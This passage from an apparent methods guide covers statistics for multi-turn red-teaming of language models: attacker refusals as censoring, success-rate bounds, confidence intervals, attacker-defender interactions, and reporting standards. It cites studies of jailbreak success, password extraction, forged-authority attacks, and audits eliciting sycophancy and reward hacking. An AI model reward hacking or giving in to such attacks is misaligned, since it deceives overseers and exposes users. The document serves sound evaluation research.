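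Before choosing a method, a tester can look for warning signs, such as a refusal rate that differs between defenders. *Neoadjuvant followed by adjuvant pembrolizumab in melanoma* raises this concern about a cancer trial that lost track of an estimated 17.5 percent of patients in one group and 11.9 percent in the other during the first six months. Another warning sign is a difference in the judge's scores just before a refusal. If the attacker mostly refused after replies that scored 3 or 4 out of 5, the lost conversations were probably closer to success than the rest.

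### How far the answer could move

No check of the log can prove that refusals were unrelated to success, because nobody saw what would have happened next. But the tester can calculate how much the answer would change if they were related. In the table below, the chance of success on each lost turn is a multiple of the rate in conversations that continued:

| Success rate on lost turns, relative to continued conversations | ASR |
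|---|---|
| Zero | 22.0% |
| Half | 24.7% |
| The same | 27.3% |
| Twice | 32.1% |
| Three times | 36.6% |
| Five times | 44.2% |

Suppose a company will accept the defender only if its ASR is below 30 percent. The life table gives 27.3 percent, so the defender passes, and it would still pass unless the success rate on lost turns reached about 1.55 times the rate in the other conversations. The company can judge whether a difference that large is plausible. Dropping the refused conversations gives 33.3 percent, which rests on a strong assumption, since the success rate on lost turns would have to be about 2.3 times the normal rate.

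The multiple should apply to each turn's own success rate, since attacks don't work equally well on every turn. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested TAP, a method that repeatedly refines an attack message. The first step produced 247 of its 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1, and the yield had fallen sharply by the third step. With such an attack, a tester who assumed that the missing later turns would succeed as often as turn 1 would overestimate the ASR. These were refinement steps rather than turns in a conversation, and an attack that saves its harmful request for the end could show the opposite pattern.

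The tester can take a success rate from a comparable group instead of choosing a multiple. *Application of the estimand framework for an emulated trial* did this for people with HIV who dropped out of a study of preventive medication. The researchers assumed they had stopped taking the medication, and simulated their later outcomes from the records of patients known to have stopped. A red-team tester could simulate the lost turns from the results of a second attacker that rarely refuses, run on the same objectives. The result would then depend on how similar the two attackers are.

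Assumptions about people who leave a study early can change its conclusion. *Early analgesic response to interventional pain procedures in hospitalized patients* compared the survival of cancer patients who did and didn't respond to pain treatment. Under standard assumptions about patients who left the study, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13, where the usual threshold is 0.05). It was also not significant when all of them were assumed to have survived the year (p = 0.21), but it was significant when all of them were assumed to have died on the day of last contact (p = 0.026).

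Another language model might also help narrow the bounds. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) uses a model to roughly measure each case, including those with missing outcomes. In a partly simulated customer-service experiment, these measurements narrowed the range of possible answers by about 89 percent on average. In red-teaming, a model could read each unfinished conversation and predict whether the attack would have worked. But methods of this kind require that, among cases with the same true outcome, the measurement be unrelated to the reason the outcome is missing. That is doubtful here, because the attacker and the predictor would read the same conversation and might react to the same signs of danger.

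### Survival analysis of multi-turn conversations

The life table is the simplest tool of survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long something takes to happen. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) applied survival analysis to multi-turn robustness, using 36,951 turns from nine models. They studied how long a model keeps to a correct answer under pressure, rather than how long it resists a harmful request.

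Each conversation began with one of 700 academic questions. If the model answered correctly, it received up to eight follow-up messages meant to change its answer, for example with misleading claims, emotional appeals or an expert's supposed opinion. The event was the first wrong answer. If the model was still correct after the eighth follow-up, the conversation was censored, meaning that any later failure would not have been observed.

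Li and colleagues then modelled the hazard, the chance of failing on a turn after surviving all the earlier ones. The Cox model, common in medicine, assumes that each feature of a conversation multiplies the hazard by the same factor on every turn. Accelerated failure time models assume that a feature lengthens or shortens the time to failure. Both kinds of model ranked conversations by risk well, but the accelerated failure time models had about half the prediction error (0.18 against 0.34 on a standard measure). Important features violated the Cox model's assumption because their effect changed during the conversation.

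Abrupt changes between one follow-up and the next had the largest effect. For GPT-4o, the Cox model estimated that such a shift multiplied the hazard by about 4.7. Greater total change over a whole conversation appeared protective, but this finding is less secure. Longer conversations have more time to accumulate change, which may explain part of the apparent benefit. The paper also reports that the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change failed early, after a median of 4.2 turns, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

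The researchers also turned one of their models into a warning system. It raised an alarm before the first wrong answer in 76 percent of the conversations that failed, and raised a false alarm in 19 percent of those that didn't.

This study had no attacker refusals because its follow-ups came from fixed templates. Every conversation continued until the model failed or reached turn eight, so censoring happened only at the planned end. In the test set, 88 of 140 conversations failed, which gives a failure rate within eight turns of 63 percent with or without a life table. An attacker's refusal ends a conversation before the planned end, at a moment that may depend on how the conversation is going. If a tester labelled refused conversations as censored and ran the same software, it would produce a curve without any warning, but the curve would rest on the same assumption as the 27.3 percent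 figure.

In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) bring survival analysis closer to red-teaming. Their system tries up to ten attack plans per harmful task, each with up to ten turns, and records which plan first succeeds. They plot the share of tasks on which an attack has succeeded after one plan, two plans and so on, then add up the points on this curve. The sum distinguishes a defender that fails quickly from one that fails just as often but later.

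The same calculation works for turns. With a life table, the curve for the 100 conversations has values of 10, 19 and 27.3 percent, which sum to 0.56. If refusals count as resistance, the values are 10, 17 and 22 percent, which sum to 0.49. The refusal detector that Talokar and colleagues use checks the defender's replies, so a tester who adopts their method needs to record the attacker's refusals separately.

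### How much the denominator matters

Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 show how scores change when researchers count different cases. Neither measures attacks, but both had many missing or spoiled results.

In Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026), in *GLOBEBENCH*, language models play the part of a software environment. A model reads a history of actions, for instance commands to a database, and predicts how the environment would respond to the next one. Anthropic's safety filters blocked many of the 1,632 tasks, nearly always because the filters associated them with cyberattacks. Three of the four affected Claude models show how much this matters:

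| Model | Refused tasks | Score with refusals as failures | Score without refused tasks | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 675 | 26.35% | 44.93% | 26 to 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 668 | 21.63% | 36.62% | 22 to 63% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,309 | 7.29% | 36.84% | 7 to 88% |

Opus 5.5 passed 430 tasks, so its two scores are 430/1,632 (26%) and 430/957 (45%). Fable 5 is far behind Fable 5.1 if refusals count as failures and slightly ahead if they don't. The bounds follow from the published counts and show how little is known about what Fable 5 could have done without the filters.

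Saban and colleagues use the lower scores for their ranking because a model that won't answer isn't useful as a simulator. They warn that the higher scores can't be compared across models, since each depends on which tasks the model answered. Opus 5.5 refused 56 percent of the programming tasks but only 16 percent of the games, and success across all models was highest on games. Leaving out its refusals therefore means scoring it on a different set of tasks from GPT-6 Astra. Scoring other models on the same 957 tasks would be fairer, although the result would apply only to those tasks.

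The refusals in GlobeBench came from the system under test. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 voice assistants on 300 calls each to an electricity company, with an AI model playing the customer. Here the fault more often lay with the customer model, as it does with the attacker model when an attacker refuses. The customer model sometimes skipped a request, gave away information too soon or hung up when it was supposed to wait.

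The researchers excluded 402 of the 4,200 calls, 305 of them because of the simulated customer and the rest because of a wrong verdict or a lost connection. They removed spoiled calls whether the assistant had passed or failed, since a customer who skips a request can make a call easier. This is less biased than dropping refused conversations in the 100-conversation example, where none of the dropped conversations can be a success. But only 36 of the excluded calls were passes, so removing them raised the overall completion rate from 27.2 to 29.1 percent.

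The top five assistants kept their order, but one called Vapi rose from last place to 11th. Its score rose from 14.7 to 20.5 percent after the researchers excluded 90 of its calls. In most of these calls, Vapi had filled the silence with stock phrases while it looked something up, and the simulated customer had hung up. Deepgram fell from 10th to 12th, although its score barely changed.

The exclusions were thus related to Vapi's behaviour, much as one defender's wording may cause an attacker to refuse more often. If real customers would have waited, the failures are due more to the simulation than to Vapi. But excluding the calls assumes that Vapi would have done as well on them as on the others. Without any assumption about the 90 calls, its score lies between 14 and 44 percent. Meyer and colleagues publish both scores, both ranks and the reasons for the exclusions, so readers can see how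 much of the ranking depends on this decision.

### Confidence intervals and repeated objectives

Sampling adds uncertainty beyond that from refusals, because another 100 conversations with the same models would give somewhat different counts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every score. For a simple success rate s from n independent conversations, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and a 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of s.

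The life table needs a different formula for the standard error because fewer conversations remain on later turns. *Actuarial Analysis of Survival after Breast Cancer Diagnosis among Lithuanian Females* gives the usual one, Greenwood's formula, which multiplies the chance of resisting every turn by the square root of the sum of d/(n(n − d)) over all turns. In the example, the standard error is 5.2 percentage points.

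| Method | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as resistance | 22% | 14 to 30% |
| Life table | 27.3% | 17 to 37% |
| Drop | 33.3% | 22 to 45% |
| Assume nothing | 22 to 56% | 14 to 66% |

The last interval runs from the lower limit for 22 percent to the upper limit for 56 percent. With 10,000 conversations and the same proportions, it would narrow to 21–57 percent. More conversations reduce the sampling error but not the 34-point gap caused by refusals.

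Miller's simple formula is unreliable when successes are very rare. If a defender resists the attack in all 30 conversations, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the tester had proved that the defender never fails. The Wilson interval, which Meyer and colleagues use, instead gives a range of 0 to 11 percent for the attack success rate.

These intervals also assume that the 100 conversations are independent. In practice, a tester may run five conversations on each of 20 objectives, and the five will often have similar results because some objectives are harder than others. If such results are perfectly correlated, the test contains only 20 independent observations. With m conversations per objective and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance grows by a factor of

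1 + (m − 1)ρ

For five conversations and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 3, about 1.73, and the interval around 22 percent widens from 14–30 to 8–36 percent. In a real benchmark, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

For a life table, the tester can get a confidence interval from a bootstrap that draws whole objectives. The software picks 20 objectives at random, allowing repeats, keeps all five conversations from each and recalculates the ASR. It does this a few thousand times, and the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. Zeng and colleagues note that a variant called the cluster wild bootstrap works better when there are few groups.

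Running more conversations on the same objectives makes the estimate more precise, but only up to a limit. In an example by Miller with questions of evenly spread difficulty, asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, and asking it four times reduces it by half. Repetition can never reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. A tester who has already run several conversations per objective will usually gain more from new objectives.

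### When to continue or repeat a conversation

Collecting the missing turns is much better than adjusting for their absence. Clark and colleagues call good follow-up by far the best solution to informative censoring, and a red-team tester can often go back and recover lost turns in a way that medical researchers can't.

The tester should continue a refused conversation from the point where it stopped instead of starting again. Restarting brings back the bias that comes from dropping refused conversations. In the example, a new conversation has a 22 percent chance of success, a 44 percent chance of three failed attacks and a 34 percent chance of refusal. If the tester restarts after every refusal until each conversation finishes without one, there will be one success for every two failures, and the ASR will again be 33.3 percent.

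Evaluators can continue a conversation that was cut short from its saved transcript, by retrying the same attacker or using a second one, so that they generate only the missing turns. This may not work for every conversation, but completing even some of them narrows the bounds on the attack success rate.

Server errors cause a milder form of the same problem. Conversations that succeed early are less likely to hit an error, so restarting only the interrupted ones inflates the ASR. In the example, the increase is less than half a percentage point if errors interrupt 2 percent of the continuing conversations after each turn. It is larger when errors are common, as with the server overloads in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*. If the tester can't resume the interrupted conversations, it is safest to repeat every conversation from the affected period, including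 those that already succeeded.

Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on the decision the ASR has to support. If only 3 of 100 conversations are incomplete, the bounds are 3 percentage points apart and any reasonable method will do. With 34 incomplete and a limit of 30 percent, bounds of 22 to 56 percent don't settle whether the ASR is below the limit. If the tester completes 30 of the 34 and finds two more successes, the bounds shrink to 24 to 28 percent, both below the limit. Sampling error is then the main uncertainty, and it makes sense to spend money on more objectives.

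## Comparing defenders across attackers

A tester who wants to rank several defenders should use the same attacker for all of them, because otherwise a difference between their attack success rates (ASRs) may come from the attackers. Even then, the comparison may be unfair, because the defenders' replies may lead the attacker to refuse more often against one defender than another, or to attack one more skilfully.

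*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) found such a difference in five-turn attacks on two models. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could still succeed after it refused on one of the first two turns. Attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely succeeded after an early refusal, and failed attacks on this model were more likely to drift towards harmless messages.

### When the gap between defenders depends on the attacker

If the gap between two defenders' scores depends on which attacker tests them, there is an attacker-by-defender interaction. Suppose again that 10 percent of real attacks succeed against defender A and 7 percent against defender B, in conversations of ten turns. Attacker 1 never refuses, while attacker 2 refuses half its turns against A and none against B:

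| | Defender A | Defender B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 65.1% | 51.6% | +13.5 points |
| Attacker 2 | 40.1% | 51.6% | −11.5 points |

The interaction is the difference between the two gaps, 13.5 − (−11.5), or 25 points. If it were zero, both attackers would give the same gap, even if one scored higher overall. Refusals cause all of the interaction here, but a difference in skill could produce the same table. Attacker 2 would also score 40.1 percent if it never refused but only 5 percent of its attacks on A worked.

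An interaction that changes only the size of the gap between two defenders is less serious than one that reverses their order, and whether it appears may depend on how the tester measures the gap. Suppose a weak attacker succeeds 10 percent of the time against one defender and 20 percent against the other, while a strong attacker succeeds 40 and 60 percent of the time. The gap doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points, but for both attackers the odds of success against the second defender are 2.25 times the odds against the first. A reversal would appear on both scales.

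Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, had three models attack each other and themselves in 21 scenarios. The attacker had up to 15 attempts and remembered the earlier ones, while the defender saw each attempt as a new conversation. The researchers then repeated the scenarios with the largest differences, with 20 runs for each pair of models. In one, the defender was a coding assistant that had to protect a previous user's password. In the other, it assessed a research paper, and the attacker used forged authority to get the paper accepted. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of 20:

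| Attacker | Password: Opus 4.6 | Password: GPT-5.4 | Password: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Paper: Opus 4.6 | Paper: GPT-5.4 | Paper: Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 13 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Opus is the weakest defender of the password whichever model attacks it. In the paper scenario, Opus and Gemini as attackers both expose a serious weakness in Gemini, but GPT-5.4 fails in all 60 of its runs. A tester who used only GPT-5.4 would have rated the three defenders as equally safe in that scenario. It is unclear from the counts whether GPT-5.4 refused or attacked badly. Jain and colleagues list attackers' refusals among the limits of their benchmark.

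### How much of a score comes from the attacker

*When No Benchmark Exists*, published in May 2026, estimates how much defenders, attackers and judges each contribute to a safety score. It introduces SimpleAudit, an open-source tool for organisations that have to choose between models before a safety benchmark exists for their language or sector. The paper's main example is a Norwegian public agency. For each scenario, an attacker holds a short conversation with the defender, and a judge rates the transcript from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4. The tool averages the ratings and rescales the result to 0–100, with higher scores meaning a safer defender.

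The researchers tested Qwen3.5 defenders of three sizes, from 4 to 35 billion parameters. Each size had a normal version and a refusal-ablated one, modified to remove the tendency to refuse. The two versions were otherwise closely matched, so a useful safety score had to differ between them. Qwen3.5 models of up to 122 billion parameters served as attackers and judges, always at least as large as the defender. The researchers ran each combination ten times and had judges of different sizes score the same transcripts.

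The scores separated the two versions. With the largest Qwen model as both attacker and judge, a randomly chosen run of the normal version outscored a randomly chosen run of the ablated one at least 98 percent of the time at every size.

The researchers then fitted a model that treats each score as the sum of separate contributions from the defender, the attacker and the judge. For each factor they calculated partial eta squared:

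η² = variation due to the factor / (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

| Factor | Qwen attackers and judges | 95% interval | With GPT-5 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 0.52 | 0.41 to 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Attacker | 0.28 | 0.21 to 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Judge | 0.25 | 0.18 to 0.34 | 0.18 |

The values in the second column add up to more than 1 because each calculation leaves out the variation due to the other two factors. As shares of the total, they are roughly 38 percent for the defender, 14 percent for the attacker and 12 percent for the judge, with 36 percent unexplained. The defender explains the most variation, as a tester would hope. But the statistical model has no term for an attacker-by-defender interaction, so any such interaction is included in the unexplained 36 percent, along with the randomness of individual runs.

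The defender's lead was also less clear among the normal versions alone, a comparison closer to choosing between real products. The values were 0.86 for the defender and 0.73 for the attacker, and their intervals overlapped slightly.

### Why judge differences cancel more easily

If a strict judge takes five points off every score, the gap between two defenders stays the same. The same would be true of an attacker that lowered every defender's score equally. The gap reflects the real difference between the defenders, any effect of the attacker or judge that differs between the two defenders, and chance.

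*When No Benchmark Exists* argues that judges mostly differ in how strict they are, while attackers change the gap between defenders. Judges can score the same transcript, but each attacker produces a different conversation and may find a weakness that another misses. The reliable judges in the study usually disagreed by no more than one step on the scale. The two largest Qwen judges gave a mild rating or a pass to about 10 percent of the cases that GPT-5 had rated as serious, compared with 4 percent when GPT-5 judged the transcripts again. The smallest judge did so for 44 percent, so the argument doesn't apply to weak judges.

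The study did not measure how much of the judges' disagreement cancels when defenders are compared. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) suggests that some of it may not cancel. When several judges rated replies from four models to 36 safety prompts, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8 percent of the variation, and disagreements about particular replies accounted for another 16.7 percent. Using the same judge for every defender removes the effect of that judge's general strictness, but disagreements about particular replies can still favour one defender. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge's errors gave two equally vulnerable defenders different scores.

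### How a very strong attacker hides differences

When GPT-5 was the attacker, the scores of the normal models fell into a narrow band, and the differences between them almost disappeared. The same thing can happen to an ASR. In the invented example below, defender B is always twice as likely as defender A to give in on a given turn, and each conversation has ten turns:

| Attacker | Success per turn, A and B | ASR against A | ASR against B | Gap |
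|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.2% and 0.4% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 1.9 points |
| Medium | 5% and 10% | 40.1% | 65.1% | 25.0 points |
| Very strong | 40% and 80% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 0.6 points |

The very strong attacker breaks both defenders nearly every time, so the ASR can't show that B breaks in fewer turns. *When No Benchmark Exists* therefore recommends an attacker whose ability suits the defenders under test. A tester can also keep the strong attacker and allow fewer turns. With one turn each, the last row would show a gap of 40 points. If real users can get such an attacker, its success against both defenders may matter more than which defender is slightly better.

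SimpleAudit's variance analysis used only one pack of eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios, because testing many packs would have cost too much. So it can't show how far the results depend on the choice of scenarios. All the defenders came from one model family, and so did every attacker and judge except GPT-5. The attacker's share of the variance also depends on which attackers are included, since it rose from 0.28 to 0.39 when the set of attackers changed.

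The researchers also used SimpleAudit to compare two other model families, Borealis and Gemma 3, on 36 scenarios. Borealis scored higher at each of four sizes, by 0.8 to 14.2 points. However, all these scores came from tests with a single attacker, so the order might have been different with another attacker.

### A possible reversal between two Llama models

*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, from June 2026, crossed eight attackers with two defenders. It tested faithfulness, meaning whether a model's answers stick to a text it has been given. Each attacker wrote three questions about each of 500 short passages, including one with a false premise. The defenders, two sizes of Llama 3.1, answered the questions, and three judge models decided by majority vote whether each answer was faithful. An unfaithful answer counted as a successful attack. The table shows the success rates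 of four of the attackers against each defender, followed by the 95 percent intervals:

| Attacker | Against 8B | Against 70B | Interval for 8B | Interval for 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.47% | 1.67% | 1.79 to 3.38% | 1.13 to 2.45% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.20% | 2.93% | 3.30 to 5.34% | 2.19 to 3.91% |
| Qwen2-72B | 6.67% | 7.33% | 5.51 to 8.04% | 6.12 to 8.76% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10.27% | 13.00% | 8.83 to 11.91% | 11.39 to 14.80% |

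Six of the eight attackers succeeded more often against the smaller defender, while Qwen2-72B and Phi-3.5-mini succeeded more often against the larger one. The average success rates across all eight are almost the same, at 5.5 and 5.4 percent, so a tester who saw only the averages would miss this difference between attackers.

The published rates suggest a reversal but don't establish one, since the disagreement may be partly chance. When Llama-3.1-8B attacks, the gap between the defenders is 0.8 points, with a 95 percent interval of about −0.2 to 1.8, so the two may be equally vulnerable to it. When Phi-3.5-mini attacks, the gap is 2.7 points in the other direction, with an interval of about 0.4 to 5.0, which excludes zero even though the intervals for the two separate scores overlap slightly. But Phi-3.5-mini has the most extreme result of eight attackers, and a test of whether the gap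 varies across all eight gives p ≈ 0.06, just above the usual threshold. These calculations also treat the three questions about each passage as independent.

Judge errors could also produce a gap of a few points between the two defenders if they affected one more than the other. Majority voting had an F1 score of only 0.325 when measured against GPT-4o's verdicts. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect judge would score 1.

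The study also provides little evidence about attacker refusals. Questions about a harmless passage give an attacker little reason to refuse, and the attackers never saw the defenders' replies. Any real interaction effect between attacker and defender would come from how well each attacker's questions happened to match each defender's weaknesses. The study tested harmful content separately, using a fixed set of prompts instead of attacker models.

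### The same attacker with different material

A tester can change how an attacker behaves without replacing the model. In *Audit tools of the trade* (October 2026), Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues gave extra material to two attackers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and measured what they then elicited from two defenders, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.5. The study used Petri, an open-source tool in which the attacker simulates a whole working environment for the defender, in this case a coding job.

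Each attacker had 60 turns. It worked with no extra material, with a real codebase for inspiration, or with transcripts of the defender's behaviour on a related benchmark. Three judges scored the defender's misbehaviour from 1 to 10, and nearly every combination had 20 runs. The table shows the average scores for sycophancy, which here meant endorsing a faulty code change under pressure from the user:

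| Attacker | Extra material | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 5.70 | 3.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codebase | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| Grok 4.5 | None | 7.40 | 2.35 |
| Grok 4.5 | Codebase | 6.50 | 2.80 |

When GPT-5.6 attacks without extra material, DeepSeek looks more sycophantic than Grok. When it attacks with the codebase, Grok looks more sycophantic by 0.9 points. That gap could easily be chance, but the 3.25-point shift between the two conditions is harder to dismiss, and the effect of the material differed between pairs of models (p = 0.001). When Grok attacks, DeepSeek is clearly the more sycophantic defender with or without the codebase.

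Extra material had a larger effect on reward hacking, in which the defender cheats to make a project's checks pass. Transcripts raised the score in all four pairs, from 4.8 to 9.1 when Grok attacked itself. But giving the attacker only the one-paragraph abstract of the benchmark's paper produced most of the same increase, and the effect of the transcripts disappeared when the researchers described the behaviour differently.

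Refusals also depended on the material. In the tests of compliance with harmful requests, a safety filter blocked GPT-5.6 as a possible cybersecurity risk, except when it had the codebase. GPT-5.6 therefore had results in only one of the three conditions, and the researchers excluded it from that analysis. Averaging its remaining runs would have compared GPT-5.6 in one condition with Grok in all three. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several attackers in a pilot.

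### Running a crossed test

In a crossed design, the tester runs every attacker against every defender on the same objectives. With three attackers, four defenders and 50 objectives, one pass takes 600 conversations. Each attacker's version, instructions and extra material should stay the same throughout. The tester should also mix the order of the runs so that a server fault or an unannounced model update doesn't affect only one defender.

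Each pairing of attacker and defender also needs repeated runs. In *ACEA* (2026), three runs of the same attack and defence against the same model gave attack success rates of 20, 0 and 20 percent. Jain and colleagues had Opus try to make a simulated shopkeeper give goods away. They at first recorded no successes in 15 runs, but Opus later succeeded in 10 of 45.

Refusals can mean that two defenders are not tested on the same objectives. Suppose an attacker tries all 20 objectives against defender A and achieves eight. Against defender B, it refuses five and achieves six of the other 15. If the tester counts refusals as failures, B looks safer, with an attack success rate of 30 percent compared with 40 percent for A. If the tester drops the refusals, both rates are 40 percent. But suppose five of the eight successes against A were on the objectives the attacker refused against B. Then, on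 the 15 objectives it tried against both, the attacker achieved three against A and six against B, so B was twice as vulnerable on those objectives.

The comparison on 15 objectives is fair to both defenders, but it leaves out the other five. The tester should try to complete those conversations, or at least report the range of possible scores for B over all 20 objectives, which is 30 to 55 percent. Two attackers may also refuse different objectives. Their scores then come from different tests, although each attacker can still give a fair comparison of the defenders.

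Each defender should also have the chance to face the same number of real attacks. If the tester can't recover the turns lost to refusals, they can compare success within a smaller number of real attacks, such as four, that nearly all unsuccessful conversations reached. This comparison doesn't test for weaknesses that appear later.

The refusal rate for each attacker-defender pair helps the tester judge whether refusals could explain a ranking. If the attacker refused 30 percent of its turns against defender B and 2 percent against defender A, B's lower attack success rate may be misleading. If B has the higher success rate despite more refusals, refusals are unlikely to explain the ranking, because a refused turn can't add a successful attack.

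The tester should look at each attacker's results before combining them. Suppose a strong attacker succeeds 40 percent of the time against both defenders, A and B, and a weak one succeeds 10 percent of the time. If the strong attacker ran 90 of the 100 conversations with A but only 50 of the 100 with B, the overall success rate would be 37 percent against A and 25 percent against B, although the defenders are equally vulnerable. Averaging the attackers' scores with equal weight avoids this error, but it can still hide a change in the defenders' ranking from one attacker to another, as in the faithfulness study.

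A ranking of defenders is more convincing if it stays the same when the attacker changes, especially if the attackers come from different developers and so have different safety training. But agreement alone is weak evidence, because three independent attackers will all rank two equally vulnerable defenders in the same order a quarter of the time by chance, ignoring ties. The size of each gap and its confidence interval therefore matter as well as its direction. If the order changes and the intervals suggest the change is real, the tester should report a separate ranking for each attacker.

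A model that attacks itself complicates the comparison. These are the ASRs across all 21 scenarios in the first experiment by Jain and colleagues, with 105 runs for each pair:

| Attacker | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% |
| Average of all three | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |
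| Average without self-attacks | 4.8% | 11.0% | 13.8% |

Gemini succeeds far more often against itself than against the other two models, so a tester might want to leave out self-attacks. That would make Opus look less than half as vulnerable as GPT-5.4, mainly because Opus is the strongest attacker and would no longer face itself. Using attackers that aren't among the defenders avoids this problem.

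### One fixed attacker or the strongest for each defender

A fixed attacker makes a test repeatable, so a company can run it on every new version of its assistant and an outside group can check the result. This works only if the attacker actually stays the same. In *ACEA*, the attacker changes over time, and one of the four models tested faced it in a different state from the other three. *ACEA* warns that any comparison between this model and the others therefore reflects a difference in attacker as well as in target.

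Keeping the attack messages fixed as well would prevent the attacker from refusing during the test, but it would create another bias. Jain and colleagues saved 62 successful series of attack messages and replayed each one three times against every defender. The replays succeeded 67 percent of the time against the defender the attacker had written them for, and 12 percent against the others. If the attacker had written most of the messages against one defender, that defender would look much weaker than the rest. Replays are therefore a poor way to rank defenders, though they do show whether an old weakness remains.

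Each defender's result against its strongest attacker gives a better idea of worst-case risk, since a determined user can switch to whichever attacker works. Panfilov and colleagues similarly scored each pair of models by its most successful attack method. In the table above, the highest rates are 14.3 percent against Opus, 15.2 percent against GPT-5.4 and 22.9 percent against Gemini. With GPT-5.4 as the only attacker, they would have been 2.9, 6.7 and 6.7 percent.

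An attacker also becomes stronger if it can practise on the defender. In *GPT-Red*, a model that could test and revise its attacks succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts, and its advantage grew with the number of attempts.

Picking the highest score introduces an upward bias, as it does in a pilot. If three attackers each have a true ASR of 10 percent and each run 105 conversations, the highest of their three scores will average about 12.5 percent. The tester should therefore measure the chosen attacker's ASR in new conversations. Every defender should also face the same candidate attackers with the same number of attempts, because a defender that faces more of either will look weaker by comparison.

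Combining several attackers finds more failures, but some of the gain comes from the extra runs. Jain and colleagues report that three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful messages as the best one alone, using three times as many runs. Against Opus, the three found 25. If Opus had made all 315 attacks on itself and kept succeeding at 14.3 percent, it would have succeeded about 45 times. The other attackers were more useful for finding new kinds of weakness. Adding them to Opus exposed one more vulnerable scenario in GPT-5.4 and three more in Gemini, but no more in Opus.

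A small fixed set of attackers is usually the better choice for routine checks of successive versions. To show that a defender can withstand determined attackers, evaluators must also search for the strongest attacker. If that attacker refuses some of the objectives, even its score may understate the worst case.

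## Reporting a test and judging someone else's report

A reader who sees only two attack success rates (ASRs) can't tell whether one defender resisted more attacks or simply received fewer. Testers can prevent this confusion by publishing a few counts, most of which their software already collects. For a multi-turn test, the minimum is:

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Attacker's name, exact version, settings and instructions | Another attacker may refuse more, attack better or reverse a ranking |
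| Planned number of turns | Success within three attacks and within ten are different quantities |
| Judge and definition of success | Testers disagree about what counts as harmful |
| Definition of an attacker refusal, and the detector's precision and recall | Missed refusals look like attacks that the defender resisted |
| Rule for refused turns | Retrying, skipping and stopping give the ASR different meanings |
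| Refusals by defender, objective and turn | An average can hide a single combination that contains most of them |
| Exposure for each defender | Two defenders may have faced different numbers of real attacks |
| Conversations by ending: success, full length, refusal, drift or error | The causes call for different corrections |
| ASR with and without unfinished conversations, and its bounds | The result may depend on how the tester counts them |
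| Anything withheld, and why | A reader may otherwise take a missing figure for a zero |

Naming the attacker model in a report is not enough, because the software around the model also shapes the attack. Meridian Labs' *inspect_petri* lists the default settings of Petri, the tool in which an attacker simulates a whole working environment. By default, the attacker gets 30 turns and may return to an earlier point in the conversation. Petri condenses the attacker's history when it grows too long, and an optional filter for unrealistic messages is off. Two testers who used the same model with Petri but with different settings may therefore have run rather different attackers.

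Counting turns is also more complicated when the attacker returns to an earlier point in the conversation. A sample result in Strands Agents' *Reading the report*, part of the documentation for an open-source toolkit for AI agents, shows an attack that lasted four turns. The attacker had also taken back two turns that the defender refused, so the defender had received six in total. A tester should report the discarded turns as well.

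A report needs to state its definition of success because there is no standard one. Wan and colleagues found six approaches to judging harm in the papers they reviewed. The most common, in 23 papers, was to reuse a definition from earlier work, and only three papers relied on human annotators.

Refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which measures refusals by the security agents under test, uses two definitions and states both. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, a run counts as refused only if it failed and either ended in a refusal or triggered a provider's content filter. On BOTS v1, which tests defensive work, a run counts as refused if a refusal or block occurred at any point, even if the agent later answered correctly. With a 10 percent refusal rate, all the runs counted as refused on Cybench failed, while those on BOTS v1 might all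 have succeeded.

*TACT-Bench* (2026) gives a good example of how to check a refusal detector, although its detector looks for refusals by the defender. Two people labelled 100 conversations without seeing the detector's labels, and on average they agreed with it on 95 percent of them (kappa 0.897). The detector had labelled 58 of the 100 as refusals, so the agreement doesn't come from giving almost every conversation the same label. Precision and recall are still worth adding, because the agreement figure doesn't separate missed refusals from false alarms.

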